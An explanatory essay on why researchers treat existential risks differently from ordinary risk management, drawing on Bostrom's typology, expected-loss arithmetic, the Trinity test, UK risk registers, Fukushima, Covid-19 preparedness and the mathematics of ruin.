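# Why existential-risk researchers plan for unprecedented worst cases, and how this differs from ordinary risk management

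## Existential risk and the claim that it needs its own approach

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The usual examples are large asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered diseases and advanced artificial intelligence. Many researchers argue that governments should plan for these risks separately from floods, industrial accidents and ordinary epidemics, even when the catastrophe is improbable and unprecedented. Insurers, engineers and civil servants already have methods for rare and severe events, but these researchers argue that those methods are inadequate for existential risks.

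### Scope, intensity and recovery

The term owes its current meaning to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford University. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, described the size of a risk by three measures: its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly each of them would suffer) and its probability. He divided scope into personal, local and global, and intensity into endurable and terminal. People can recover from an endurable disaster, or at least find ways of living with the damage. A terminal disaster kills its victims or cripples them for good. The result is a grid of six cells, here with one example in each:

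| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | A world war with conventional weapons | An asteroid impact that kills the whole species |

Existential risks occupy the bottom right cell. A conventional world war and a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years both fall outside it, because humanity could eventually recover from either. Bostrom adds that an endurable disaster may still be horrible, and may be terminal for the individuals and peoples it strikes.

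Human extinction is hard to bring about. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of possible causes, notes that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. A wider term, global catastrophic risk, means a risk of serious harm to civilisation worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. By this definition, every existential risk is also a global catastrophic risk, but most global catastrophes would not be existential. Usage varies, however, and *The existential risk space of climate change* (2022) notes that existential risk can be either a subset of global catastrophic risk or a synonym for it. The United States Congress wrote both terms into law in December 2022, and the U.S. Code now limits existential risk to outcomes that would result in human extinction.

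Existential catastrophes include more than extinction. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives three other scenarios that analysts of existential risk worry about at least as much. In the first, a nuclear war or pandemic leaves a small population at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never returns. In the second, a totalitarian regime takes permanent control of the world, and most future people live badly under it. In the third, extreme climate change permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support. People survive in all three, but they cannot get back what they lost. Greaves also observes that the term should be "premature extinction", since humanity will die out at some point whatever anyone does.

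Ageing exposes a flaw in the 2002 grid. It affects everyone and kills nearly everyone who escapes other causes of death, so it looks both global and terminal, yet humanity carries on. *A New Typology of Risks* (2015), an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, attributes the flaw to confusing a population with its members. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) extended the scale of scope to cover harm that lasts for many generations, or for almost all of them. Under this version, an existential catastrophe must crush the prospects of nearly all future generations, so ageing no longer qualifies.

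The grid also faces a moral objection. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, complains that it puts historical violence on a planetary scale in a less serious category, and that genocide cannot count as an existential risk because it strikes one people. One reply is that the grid sorts disasters by who could recover from them, not by how wicked they are. But Bostrom also wrote that the worst catastrophes on record, including the world wars and the plague, were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Anyone who objects to that sentence disagrees with him about value, and renaming the cells would not resolve that disagreement.

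### Expected loss and two kinds of probability

Risk managers often compare hazards by expected loss, which they calculate by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results. If a town has a 1 in 10 chance of a flood that would kill 100 people and a 1 in 100 chance of one that would kill 2,000, the expected loss is 10 plus 20, or 30 deaths. A hazard with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive has an expected loss of 8,000 deaths, although it will almost certainly kill nobody.

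Two Oxford researchers, Beckstead and Ord (2014), rely on this arithmetic in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, a chapter they wrote for the annual report of the British government's Chief Scientific Adviser. They argue that the stakes are so large that "even an extremely small risk can carry an unacceptably large expected cost". The multiplication is correct, but it does not settle whether a government should treat 8,000 expected deaths from a remote possibility as it would treat 8,000 certain ones. Much of the dispute over existential risk depends on that question.

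It also doesn't settle where the one-in-a-million figure comes from. The probability of a road accident is an observed frequency, the number of crashes divided by the number of journeys. Nobody can calculate this for human extinction, so the figure has to be a subjective probability, a degree of belief given the available evidence. Writers on the subject commonly use the word "risk" in both situations, and *Life-Suspending Technologies, Cryonics, and Catastrophic Risks* (2024) explicitly applies it to events whether or not statistics can determine their probability.

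Beckstead and Ord discuss a survey that shows how an estimate of existential risk differs from an accident rate. In 2012 Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers about machines able to do most human jobs. Only 29 replied, and the median respondent gave an 8% chance that the overall effect would be "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Beckstead and Ord warn against taking this figure at face value. It is a measure of personal confidence rather than an observed frequency, and the respondents' expertise is in building AI systems, not in forecasting what such systems will do to society.

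Economists sometimes use bets to measure such beliefs, but Bostrom remarks that only a fool would bet on human extinction, since the winner could never collect. His 2013 paper instead defines the relevant probability as roughly the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have on the evidence available now. By this standard, a subjective probability can be a bad one if it ignores evidence or rests on a mistake.

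### A risk that turned out to be impossible

If probability is a matter of evidence, a decision-maker can face a real risk of something that could never have happened. The best-known case is the first test of an atomic bomb. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts that at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the fear that a fission explosion might set off nuclear fusion in the atmosphere. In this scenario, the bomb would heat the air until nitrogen nuclei fused, and the energy they released would heat more air, spreading the reaction around the planet.

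The reaction could sustain itself and spread only if the hot air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation. Three of the project's scientists, including Teller, summarised the calculations in a 1946 report. They found that the losses always exceed the gains, as Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports, but still called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood settled the question in 1979, concluding in *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves* that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could carry such a detonation under any circumstances.

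Bostrom nevertheless calls the July 1945 test the first human-made existential risk. The people who decided to go ahead did not have the physics of 1979, and if what they knew left some chance of igniting the air, they were running a risk. Bostrom's 2013 paper gives the example of a cave that might have a hungry lion in it. If you cannot tell whether it does, the cave is unsafe for you, even if it's empty. Research can therefore reduce this kind of risk by changing only what people know.

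It is hard to decide whose beliefs count. Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, said in 1982 that he "didn't believe" the ignition idea "from the first minute"; according to the magazine Nautilus, he had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. Arthur Compton, another senior physicist on the project, took the idea more seriously. According to Inside Science, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run the chance of ending mankind. Bostrom's ideally reasonable observer excludes idle fears, but it's not obvious how far such an observer would have agreed with Compton. If Bethe's objections were already decisive, the risk in 1945 was far smaller than the story usually implies. Beckstead and Ord try to limit the problem by asking for precautions only against risks with "a sufficient baseline of scientific plausibility". This helps,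 but people can disagree about the baseline too.

### Three senses of "unprecedented"

Discussions of existential risk rely heavily on the word "unprecedented", which can mean that there is no past instance of the outcome, the cause or the scale.

Human extinction would be an unprecedented outcome, although extinction is common among species. Bostrom cites an estimate that 99% of all species that ever lived have died out. The atomic bomb of 1945 was an unprecedented cause, since nobody had set off a nuclear explosion before. *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (2021) describes the bomb's power as unlike anything humankind had witnessed, and says that its makers had to develop virtually every aspect of the test from nothing.

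For unprecedented scale, take a pandemic worse than any in history. Pandemics are familiar, and Spanish flu and HIV each killed tens of millions. Beckstead and Ord argue that natural selection limits how destructive a natural disease can become, because a sufficiently deadly and contagious pathogen would eliminate the hosts on which it depends. Genetic engineering could remove that limit. (The engineering would be a new cause as well, so one scenario can be unprecedented in more than one way.)

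These differences affect how much anyone can know. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but scientists can use the record of smaller impacts to estimate how often a very large one will hit the Earth. Bostrom grants this in a footnote, then says that most of the serious existential risks have no precedent. He mainly means risks from future technologies, where both the cause and the outcome would be new.

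Most unprecedented events do not threaten anyone's survival. The Trinity bomb exploded with the force of roughly 20,000 tons of TNT, and the atmosphere did not burn. Beckstead and Ord also use "unprecedented" to describe the improvement in British health over the past 150 years, when life expectancy rose from about 40 years to 80. Novelty removes one source of reassurance, a record of having survived the same thing before. Anyone arguing that something could end humanity still has to explain how it would do so.

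### Bostrom's four reasons

Bostrom claims that existential risks have a cluster of features that make ordinary risk management ineffective, and he gives four reasons.

He begins by arguing that trial and error cannot work for human extinction. Societies have mostly learned to handle dangers by suffering them, limiting the damage and doing better next time, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. Societies must therefore take precautions and accept their costs beforehand, based on foresight alone.

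The next reason is that existing laws, moral norms and security policies grew out of experience with other hazards, such as wars, earthquakes, epidemics, and accidents like Chernobyl and Bhopal. Bostrom thinks we cannot necessarily rely on them for dangers of another kind. *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* (2025) gives some support for this, reporting that national risk assessments have traditionally overlooked global catastrophic risks. But institutions can change. U.S. law, for example, requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk and to report to Congress every ten years. The law's examples of such risks include supervolcanoes, asteroid impacts and emerging technologies.

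Another reason is economic. Safety from extinction is a global public good, which means that everyone benefits from it, including those who pay nothing towards it. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods, and Beckstead and Ord add that states do too. They argue that even a large country that serves its own citizens well has an incentive to leave part of the cost to others, and that for some threats a single country that refuses to cooperate could cause severe problems for everyone. Bostrom goes further, saying that respect for national sovereignty is no legitimate excuse for inaction against a major existential risk, but that is a political conclusion that the economic argument does not establish.

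His last reason is the loss to future generations. Counting their welfare multiplies the harm of an existential catastrophe by a factor that depends on how much we discount distant future benefits. Ethicists dispute this, and Greaves notes that under some theories of value, premature extinction is not enormously bad, or not bad at all.

Beckstead and Ord brought much of this argument to the British government. They judge that the risks of new technologies have so far been small compared with the benefits, but that threats to large parts of the globe may be an exception. They add two practical difficulties: the technologies may develop fast enough to catch politicians off guard, and the costs of regulation would fall on a few industries and regulators, while its benefits would be thinly spread and hard to see.

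The four reasons need to be tested in different ways. It is almost a logical truth that nobody learns from extinction, but this leaves open how much people can learn from smaller disasters and near misses. The claim about institutions is factual, so testing it requires looking at what institutions do. Public goods are undersupplied, but this problem is hardly unique to existential risk, since governments also face it with disease surveillance and carbon emissions. The loss to future generations is an ethical question that data about disasters cannot settle.

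Part of the claim about institutions is a guess about psychology. Bostrom suggests that people may not take existential risks seriously enough "simply because we have never yet witnessed such disasters". James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, describes the opposite tendency. "We tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones," he told Broad and Metz in *AI could possibly end humanity*, a New York Times article of September 2026. He gave the example that people drive more often than they fly, and so wrongly think airlines are more dangerous than cars. He said that people neither understand artificial intelligence nor feel in control of it, so it causes great social concern.

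Both men could be partly right. A public can be frightened of a new technology while its government spends little on preventing the worst outcome, and alarm over something in the news is different from concern about a catastrophe nobody can picture. Neither claim is a finding, since Hammitt was commenting to reporters and Bostrom hedged his with a "might". Both claims are also hard to check. Accident records can show that people fear flying too much compared with driving, but there is no such record for human extinction, so anyone who says that people worry about it too little or too much must first defend an estimate of how likely it is.

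## How ordinary risk management works and what it calls a worst case

Insurers, engineers and civil servants also have to plan for events that have rarely or never happened. They work in a cycle of identifying hazards, estimating the likelihood and harm of each, ranking them, acting on the most important, watching for changes, and revising their estimates when something goes wrong. The British government publishes much of how it does this, so its process is a good test of Bostrom's claim that we cannot necessarily rely on institutions that grew out of experience with other hazards to manage existential risks.

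### The cycle, step by step

Britain keeps a classified list of the most serious emergencies it could face, called the National Security Risk Assessment. The public version is the National Risk Register, and the current edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July 2026. Officials identify risks by consulting government departments, scientists, universities and industry. Each risk then gets an owner, usually the department that handles the subject day to day. For example, the health department owns pandemics, and the energy department owns a national power cut.

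The risk's owner estimates its likelihood and impact. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), owners rely on data, models and expert analysis for accidents and natural hazards. For attacks, they weigh what an attacker wants and is able to do against how vulnerable the target is. Impact covers seven kinds of harm, including deaths and injuries, economic damage and disruption to essential services. Each kind gets a score from 0 to 5, and officials combine the seven scores into one.

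The results go on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives five bands of likelihood: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. Each band is about five times higher than the one below it, so a small grid can hold both a heatwave and a pandemic. Impact runs from "minor" to "catastrophic". Officials also rate their confidence in each score, and expert panels challenge the estimates.

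A town that might flood can then stop building on low ground, raise a wall, buy insurance or accept the damage. National governments have the same options, but they also prepare for consequences that many emergencies share, since a hospital needs backup power whether a storm or a cyber attack has cut the supply. The Cabinet Office's progress report *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) describes an internal check of 23 such response capabilities against the government's worst-case scenarios.

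Revisions often follow accidents, including those in other countries. Officials updated their scenario for a national power cut after the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, and they added a risk called "digital resilience failure" after the global IT outage of July 2024. But the cycle doesn't depend entirely on trial and error. Officials also raised the impact score for a loss of drinking water to catastrophic because further analysis indicated much worse effects on essential services than they had expected.

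### Pricing a flood

Engineers and insurers describe rare events by their return period. A river has a 1% chance in any year of reaching or passing its 100-year flood level. Such floods come at irregular intervals, and someone who lives beside the river for 30 years has about a 26% chance of seeing at least one. Few rivers have records long enough to show how often the largest floods occur, so hydrologists fit a statistical curve to the floods they have measured and extend it to bigger ones.

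In a hypothetical town, flood damage begins at the 10-year level. A 50-year flood would cost the town £20 million, a 100-year flood £40 million and a 1,000-year flood £160 million. To find the expected annual loss, an analyst divides the possible floods into bands, multiplies the average loss in each band by the chance that the year's worst flood falls there, then adds the results.

| Worst flood of the year | Chance | Average loss | Expected annual loss |
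|---|---|---|---|
| Between the 10-year and 50-year levels | 8% | £10m | £0.80m |
| Between the 50-year and 100-year levels | 1% | £30m | £0.30m |
| Between the 100-year and 1,000-year levels | 0.9% | £100m | £0.90m |
| Above the 1,000-year level | 0.1% | £160m | £0.16m |
| All floods | | | £2.16m |

The averages are simple midpoints, and the last row assumes that no flood costs more than the 1,000-year one. A wall that stopped every flood up to the 100-year level would save £1.1 million a year, so on these figures the town should build it if it costs less than that per year. About half of the expected loss would remain, all of it from floods that most residents will never see. A competent flood manager already takes these floods into account.

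### Planning for events nobody has seen

Insurance regulators go further. Under the European Union's Solvency II rules, an insurer must hold enough capital that its losses over a year have at most a 1-in-200 chance of exceeding it. Insurers don't have 200 years of relevant claims, so they can simulate, say, 10,000 possible years of storms, accidents and market crashes, sort them by loss, and hold enough capital to cover all but the worst 50.

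An insurer that exactly met this standard every year for 40 years would have about an 18% chance of at least one year that exceeded it. Regulators accept this because one insurer can fail without causing the whole insurance system to fail. The rule also sets no limit on how bad the worst 50 years may be, which matters a great deal if losses have a heavy tail, meaning a few enormous events account for most of the total.

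Engineers call the conditions that a structure must withstand its design basis. For a large dam above a town, this may be the 10,000-year flood, whose size has to come from a model because nobody has kept river records for that long. It may instead be the "probable maximum flood", an estimate of the largest flood that the local weather and terrain could produce. For a nuclear reactor, the design basis includes earthquakes, floods and a range of equipment failures.

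Fault-tree analysis lets engineers estimate the probability of an accident that has never happened. The analyst starts from the accident and works backwards to the failures that could cause it. If any one of several rare failures could cause the accident alone, the analyst adds their probabilities. If several must happen together, the analyst multiplies them. Suppose a reactor loses outside power about once in ten years, and overheats only if both of its backup generators then fail to start. If each generator fails once in 100 attempts, the chance of overheating is 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000 per year. Engineers can estimate this even if the reactor has never overheated, because power cuts and generator tests happen often enough to count. American regulators used the method in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor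 per year.

The multiplication is right only if the generators fail independently. If 5% of generator failures have a cause that disables both at once, such as contaminated fuel, the chance of overheating rises to about 1 in 17,000, roughly six times the first answer. Risk analysts know about this problem. The US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) deals with it by using conditional probabilities, so that the estimate for each step depends on what has already gone wrong.

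Ordinary risk managers do more than count past disasters, and researchers on existential risk have borrowed some of these tools. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox list fault trees, opinion polls and simple models among the existing techniques, and say that each has benefits and limitations.

### The wave at Fukushima

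The design basis for tsunamis at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant was much too low. When TEPCO, the plant's owner, applied to build it in the 1960s, it assumed a maximum height of 3.1 metres, based on the waves that reached a nearby port after the Chilean earthquake of 1960. TEPCO raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and to about 6.1 metres in 2009. On 11 March 2011 the water rose to about 15 metres in places around the reactors, which stood on ground 10 metres above sea level.

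The earthquake had already cut the outside power. The flood then disabled nearly all the backup generators, along with electrical panels and the seawater pumps that carried away heat. Three reactors melted down. The flood was the kind of shared cause that can invalidate a fault tree, because the backups were independent only while the site stayed dry.

TEPCO had some warning. In 2008 its staff calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site. They based this on a government body's view that a great earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, the undersea fault off the coast. Managers asked for more study instead of building defences. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the independent commission that Japan's parliament set up to investigate the accident, called it "a profoundly manmade disaster". The commission reported in 2012 that TEPCO and the regulators had known since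 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power.

The accident is weaker evidence for Bostrom than it first appears. A tsunami of this general kind was not unprecedented, since geologists had found deposits from a very large one that struck the same coast in 869. The 2008 calculation also came close to the right height using ordinary methods. The organisation was unwilling to spend money on an answer it found hard to believe, and better ordinary risk management might have fixed that. But people planning for existential risk would face the same reluctance, and they would have no evidence of an earlier event to persuade sceptical managers.

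### What the British register means by a worst case

The British government plans for emergencies by writing a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk. Its 2026 guide defines this as "the worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes". The aim is to make planners look beyond the most likely outcome without spending all their resources on the most frightening one. According to an internal guide released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), risk owners should write a scenario that is "challenging yet plausible".

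UK officials used to consider only events "reasonably likely to happen" within five years, and then chose a challenging version of each, according to an older method chapter from the Government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*. Today's register includes scenarios with a chance below 0.2%, but a risk's owner can leave out extreme versions of it. For example, a severe pandemic belongs in the register, but the owner can leave out one that kills nearly everyone.

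The published definition gives no number for "highly unlikely". The verbal scale in the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) uses that phrase for a chance of 5–25%, but the definition cannot mean this, because it would exclude most of the register. The cut-off must therefore be a judgement made by the risk owner and the experts. This is understandable, because many of these events have no reliable frequency, but it means that the most extreme version of a hazard can be excluded before anyone has estimated its probability.

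The likelihood score also depends on the period it covers. For accidents and natural hazards, it is based on the chance that the scenario happens at least once in the next five years. For attacks, the period is two years, because malicious threats change faster. A catastrophe with a 1-in-10,000 chance each year has only about a 0.05% chance of occurring within five years, but about a 1% chance within a century. The British matrix would put it in the lowest likelihood band, which has no lower limit, so it would get the same score as something a thousand times rarer.

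The impact scale has a similar problem at the top. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* reports that the lowest band for deaths is one to eight and the highest is anything above 1,000. An accident that killed 2,000 people and a disease that killed every person in Britain would both get the top score for deaths. This is tolerable for a planner comparing floods with train crashes, but the score is no help in deciding how much more to spend on preventing the disease than the accident.

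The register also deliberately leaves out some risks. It covers acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response, and leaves slower ones to the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers 26, including climate change and artificial intelligence. When a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI, the Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government treats AI as a chronic risk. The government withholds some sensitive risks from the public version, and the register's scoring focuses on harm within Britain even when the event happens abroad.

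These choices make sense for the people who use the register. Officials want a representative set of scenarios that shows which capabilities the country needs, such as emergency power or extra hospital beds, and they have never claimed that it lists every danger. A local fire chief can plan for a two-week flood in a large city, but emergency services can't plan a response to a scenario in which everyone dies. It would be a mistake, though, for ministers to treat a list made for emergency responders as a complete account of what could go wrong.

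### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

Covid-19 tested this system. For years the British government had considered a pandemic one of its most serious risks, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, examined why the country was still badly prepared. The two relevant scenarios in the 2019 assessment were an influenza pandemic that made half the population ill and killed 820,000 people, and a new infectious disease that made 2,000 people ill and killed 200.

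Officials based the smaller scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003 and assumed that basic contact tracing would bring it under control. No scenario covered a pandemic of a new disease other than influenza. The expert committee on dangerous pathogens had warned that an outbreak of a new disease was likely, but said it could not yet estimate the likelihood or impact more precisely. The chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the UK "prepared for the wrong pandemic," and the Inquiry found that the health department made a significant error in basing the scenario only on SARS despite the committee's warning.

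Covid-19 killed well over 200,000 people in Britain, far fewer than the 820,000 in the government's worst-case influenza scenario. The planners had imagined something deadlier but were still unready, because they had given too little thought to the different skills, equipment and infrastructure that another kind of disease would require. Raising the death toll in the scenario would not have corrected this mistake.

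Planners had also concentrated on coping with illness and death and largely neglected prevention. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when the pandemic began, told the Inquiry that the risk register was based on the assumption that large numbers of people would fall ill, and included no action to stop this. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, partly agreed. He accepted that officials had thought too little about how to stop a pandemic, but said it was also sensible to plan for what to do if everything else failed. The government had also not assessed the side effects of lockdown, which contributed to a 25% fall in national output between February and April 2020.

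Some witnesses described the pandemic as a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. The Inquiry rejected this because two earlier coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS, had already made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. The Fukushima disaster also closely resembled earlier events. Both cases show that institutions can overlook a variation on something familiar. They do not show that ordinary methods fail against something truly new, but the same institutions seem unlikely to do better with a danger that has no precedent.

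Officials relied on one scenario partly because they assumed that a plan for influenza would overlap considerably with one for any other disease that spreads easily through the air. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's civil emergencies unit from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that it was not reasonable to plan for everything that could happen, and that her unit did not realistically have the capacity for multiple pandemic scenarios. She favoured building general capabilities and adapting them quickly. The Inquiry still thought the lack of a scenario for a new pandemic disease was a fundamental error.

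The Inquiry concluded that officials should give less weight to likelihood and plan for unlikely events too. It recommended moving from single worst-case scenarios to a wider range, and abolishing the system in which one department leads on emergencies that affect the whole country. The UK Government (2025) kept the lead departments but strengthened the Cabinet Office's role alongside them, and began developing a pilot to compare the country's capabilities with a broader set of scenarios. It is also reviewing how the national assessment can consider several scenarios for one risk, with changes due from 2027. These steps all followed the pandemic, as Bostrom would expect.

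### Boyd and Wilson on the missing risks

New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson published a broader critique of national risk assessments in 2023. They argue that these assessments omit almost all of the largest risks, including threats to human survival, and that the rankings depend on assumptions governments do not always state. They tested how rankings depend on assumptions by varying the time horizon, scenario, ranking rule, and discount rate (how much less a harm counts for each year it lies in the future) for a demonstration set of risks.

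The British scenarios show how much such choices can matter. In 2019 a new infectious disease looked like a minor risk beside influenza because officials had modelled it on SARS. If they had assumed that it could spread like influenza, that change alone might have made the estimated number of deaths thousands of times higher.

Boyd and Wilson then ask how existential and global catastrophic risks would rank under conservative assumptions. They use simple measures of probability and impact, discount the future heavily, and count only harm to people alive at the time. Even so, they find these risks far more important than their absence from national registers would suggest.

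A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose human extinction had a 1-in-100,000 chance of occurring each year. Britain has about 69 million people, so the expected loss in Britain alone would be 690 deaths a year. A disaster that killed 1,000 people and had a 5% chance of happening within five years would have an expected loss of only 10 deaths a year. The expected loss from extinction is much larger even without counting future generations, which makes it harder to dismiss the argument as a dispute about ethics.

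The result still depends on the invented 1-in-100,000 figure. If the true figure were a hundred times smaller, the two risks would be roughly equal. Boyd and Wilson acknowledge the uncertainty and propose that governments use an interactive tool to discuss their assumptions openly with experts and the public. A government could also reply that a risk missing from the register may appear elsewhere. For example, Britain has a separate strategy for biological threats, and the United States now has a legal duty to assess global catastrophic risks.

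Sam Hilton, then an affiliate of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reached a similar view of the British system. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, which drew on twelve interviews with civil servants, he told a parliamentary committee that the national assessment did not sufficiently explore risks that are improbable but very damaging, or whose likelihood is hard to estimate. Like Boyd and Wilson, he works on catastrophic risk and could be expected to want more attention for it. The Covid-19 Inquiry did not start from that concern, but it also found that officials relied too heavily on likelihood.

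### What the cycle takes for granted

Ordinary risk management assumes that comparable past cases exist, that losses have a limit, that the manager survives, and that somebody owns the risk.

Analysts can estimate the chance of a catastrophe from records of lesser events. They can use a fault tree to estimate the chance of a meltdown from records of pump and generator failures, and a hydrologist can estimate the chance of a flood larger than any on record. Both estimates require closely related data and a reason to think that the same pattern continues. Asteroid impacts meet these conditions reasonably well. It's much less clear which component failures an analyst should count for an engineered disease or a future AI system.

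The expected annual loss in the flood table depends heavily on the upper limit to losses, which is £160 million in the last row. If the town also lay below a dam with a 1-in-10,000 chance of collapsing each year, and a collapse would cost £10 billion, the dam would add £1 million to the expected annual loss, increasing it by nearly half. Analysts who know about the dam can add a row for it, but if they have based the upper limit on past floods, they cannot see from the calculation that the row is missing.

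Insurers, towns and power companies can suffer terminal disasters in Bostrom's sense, but somebody else normally survives to revise the rules. Japan's parliament could investigate TEPCO, and a British inquiry could question the ministers who had prepared for influenza. If an insurer collapses, its regulator can ask whether the 1-in-200 rule was strict enough. Human extinction would leave nobody to carry out this review, which is the last step in the risk management cycle.

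Ownership of risks is a practical matter, and the one governments could most easily change. The British system gives each risk to the department with the most relevant knowledge, but the Inquiry found that a pandemic was too large for one department to manage. An existential risk would also cross every national border, and no British minister is responsible for whether a laboratory in another country takes the same precautions as Britain.

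## Catastrophes that leave no chance to learn

Bostrom's first reason for planning separately for existential risks is that trial and error cannot work for them. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Societies make dangerous things safer mainly by suffering failures they can survive and then correcting what went wrong.
2. Nobody can correct anything after an existential catastrophe.
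3. Protection against an existential catastrophe therefore has to be in place before the first one happens.

The conclusion is hard to deny for any danger that allows only one failure. But smaller disasters of the same kind might come first and teach people enough to prevent the big one. When Bostrom calls learning from experience "unworkable", he also assumes that these smaller disasters won't happen or won't teach enough. Most of the disagreement is about that assumption.

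Societies learn a lot from failure. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and share lessons, and operators in other countries formed a similar association after Chernobyl. But engineers also use fault trees to find weaknesses before anything goes wrong.

Burton, in *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk*, explains the difficulty with an idea from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson. People and animals learn by trial and error, but they also form habits that work on a class of problems, so they make fewer errors on each new problem of that kind. Burton thinks existential risk requires us to acquire such habits without the errors that normally produce them. This may overstate the problem, since people already have useful habits from other dangers, such as keeping backups and testing a machine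 at low power first. It's unclear how well those habits would work against something new.

### How a small risk adds up

Suppose a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. The chance of avoiding it for a century is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%, which leaves a 9.5% chance that it happens. Over a thousand years, that chance rises to 63%.

Now suppose the world has 400 power plants, and each has the same 0.1% annual chance of a serious accident.

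| Period | Chance of catastrophe for one civilisation | Expected accidents among 400 plants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1% | 4 |
| 100 years | 9.5% | 40 |
| 1,000 years | 63% | 400 |

The plants would have an accident every two and a half years on average. Each might be terrible for the people nearby, but engineers at the other plants could find out what went wrong and fix their own plants. If every accident let them cut the failure rate by a fifth, ten accidents would cut it by almost 90%. A civilisation facing the same annual risk as a single plant would probably go for centuries without a catastrophe, but the first one would end it, so it could not use what went wrong to reduce the risk.

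The 0.1% figure is invented, and a real risk need not stay constant. A small annual risk becomes a near certainty only if nobody keeps reducing it fast enough. If the risk started at 0.1% and fell by a hundredth of its value each year, the total chance of catastrophe over all future years would be about 9.5%, the same as over one century at a constant 0.1%.

### Ruin

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) uses "ruin" for a loss from which there is no recovery. The term comes from probability theory and insurance. A gambler who has lost his whole fortune can't place another bet, and an extinct species can't return. The paper describes ruin as an absorbing barrier, meaning that a process stops on reaching it, however good its prospects were.

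Judging risks of ruin one at a time can hide how they accumulate. Someone who takes a 1-in-10,000 risk of ruin and survives may think it reasonable to take the same risk again. Over 10,000 rounds, the chance of ruin is about 63%.

An average over many players can hide this. A bet might add 10% to a player's money 99 times in 100 and take all of it the other time. If 100 people each bet once, about one will be ruined, but the group as a whole can expect to gain about 9%. A player who stakes everything 100 times in a row has a 63% chance of ending with nothing. Across a huge crowd of such players, the average fortune would still be about 5,000 times the original stake, because the survivors would be so rich. Taleb draws this contrast between many gamblers and one in a later book, *Skin in the Game* (2018).

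A regulator who oversees many insurers is like the group and can accept that a few will fail, whereas humanity is more like the single player. Averages are still useful. Economists usually assume that people value each extra pound less than the last, and on that assumption a sensible player would refuse to keep staking everything.

Taleb and colleagues go much further, treating the harm of ruin as infinite, so that no benefit could outweigh any real chance of it. They derive a strict precautionary rule from this. Such a rule does not follow from the way repeated risks accumulate, because a 1-in-10,000 risk that people take only once is still a 1-in-10,000 risk.

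They confine their rule to harm that could spread across the world. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis can handle small-scale nuclear power, because its accidents are local and scientists have studied them extensively. They think genetically modified crops could cause harm that spreads globally, and would severely restrict them. This view of the crops depends on a contested judgement about biology, which the mathematics of ruin can't settle.

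### When smaller disasters teach

Bostrom grants that small asteroids help scientists estimate the chance of a large impact. They also let people practise a defence without waiting for a large impact. In 2022, NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit, which tested a way to deflect a more dangerous one.

These lessons apply to large asteroids because small and large ones obey the same physics. Other dangers may appear only above a threshold. Before the first atomic test, for example, even a series of cooler explosions that left the atmosphere unharmed would not have been evidence enough that a hotter one would leave it unignited.

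An engineered pandemic would fall in between. Governments learned a lot from Covid-19 about testing, vaccines and lockdowns, which would be useful against a deadlier disease. They could not learn from it whether food and electricity supplies would survive if most workers were dying or too frightened to leave home. Near misses, such as false alarms of a nuclear attack, can also expose faults, though it is harder to judge from them how likely a catastrophe is.

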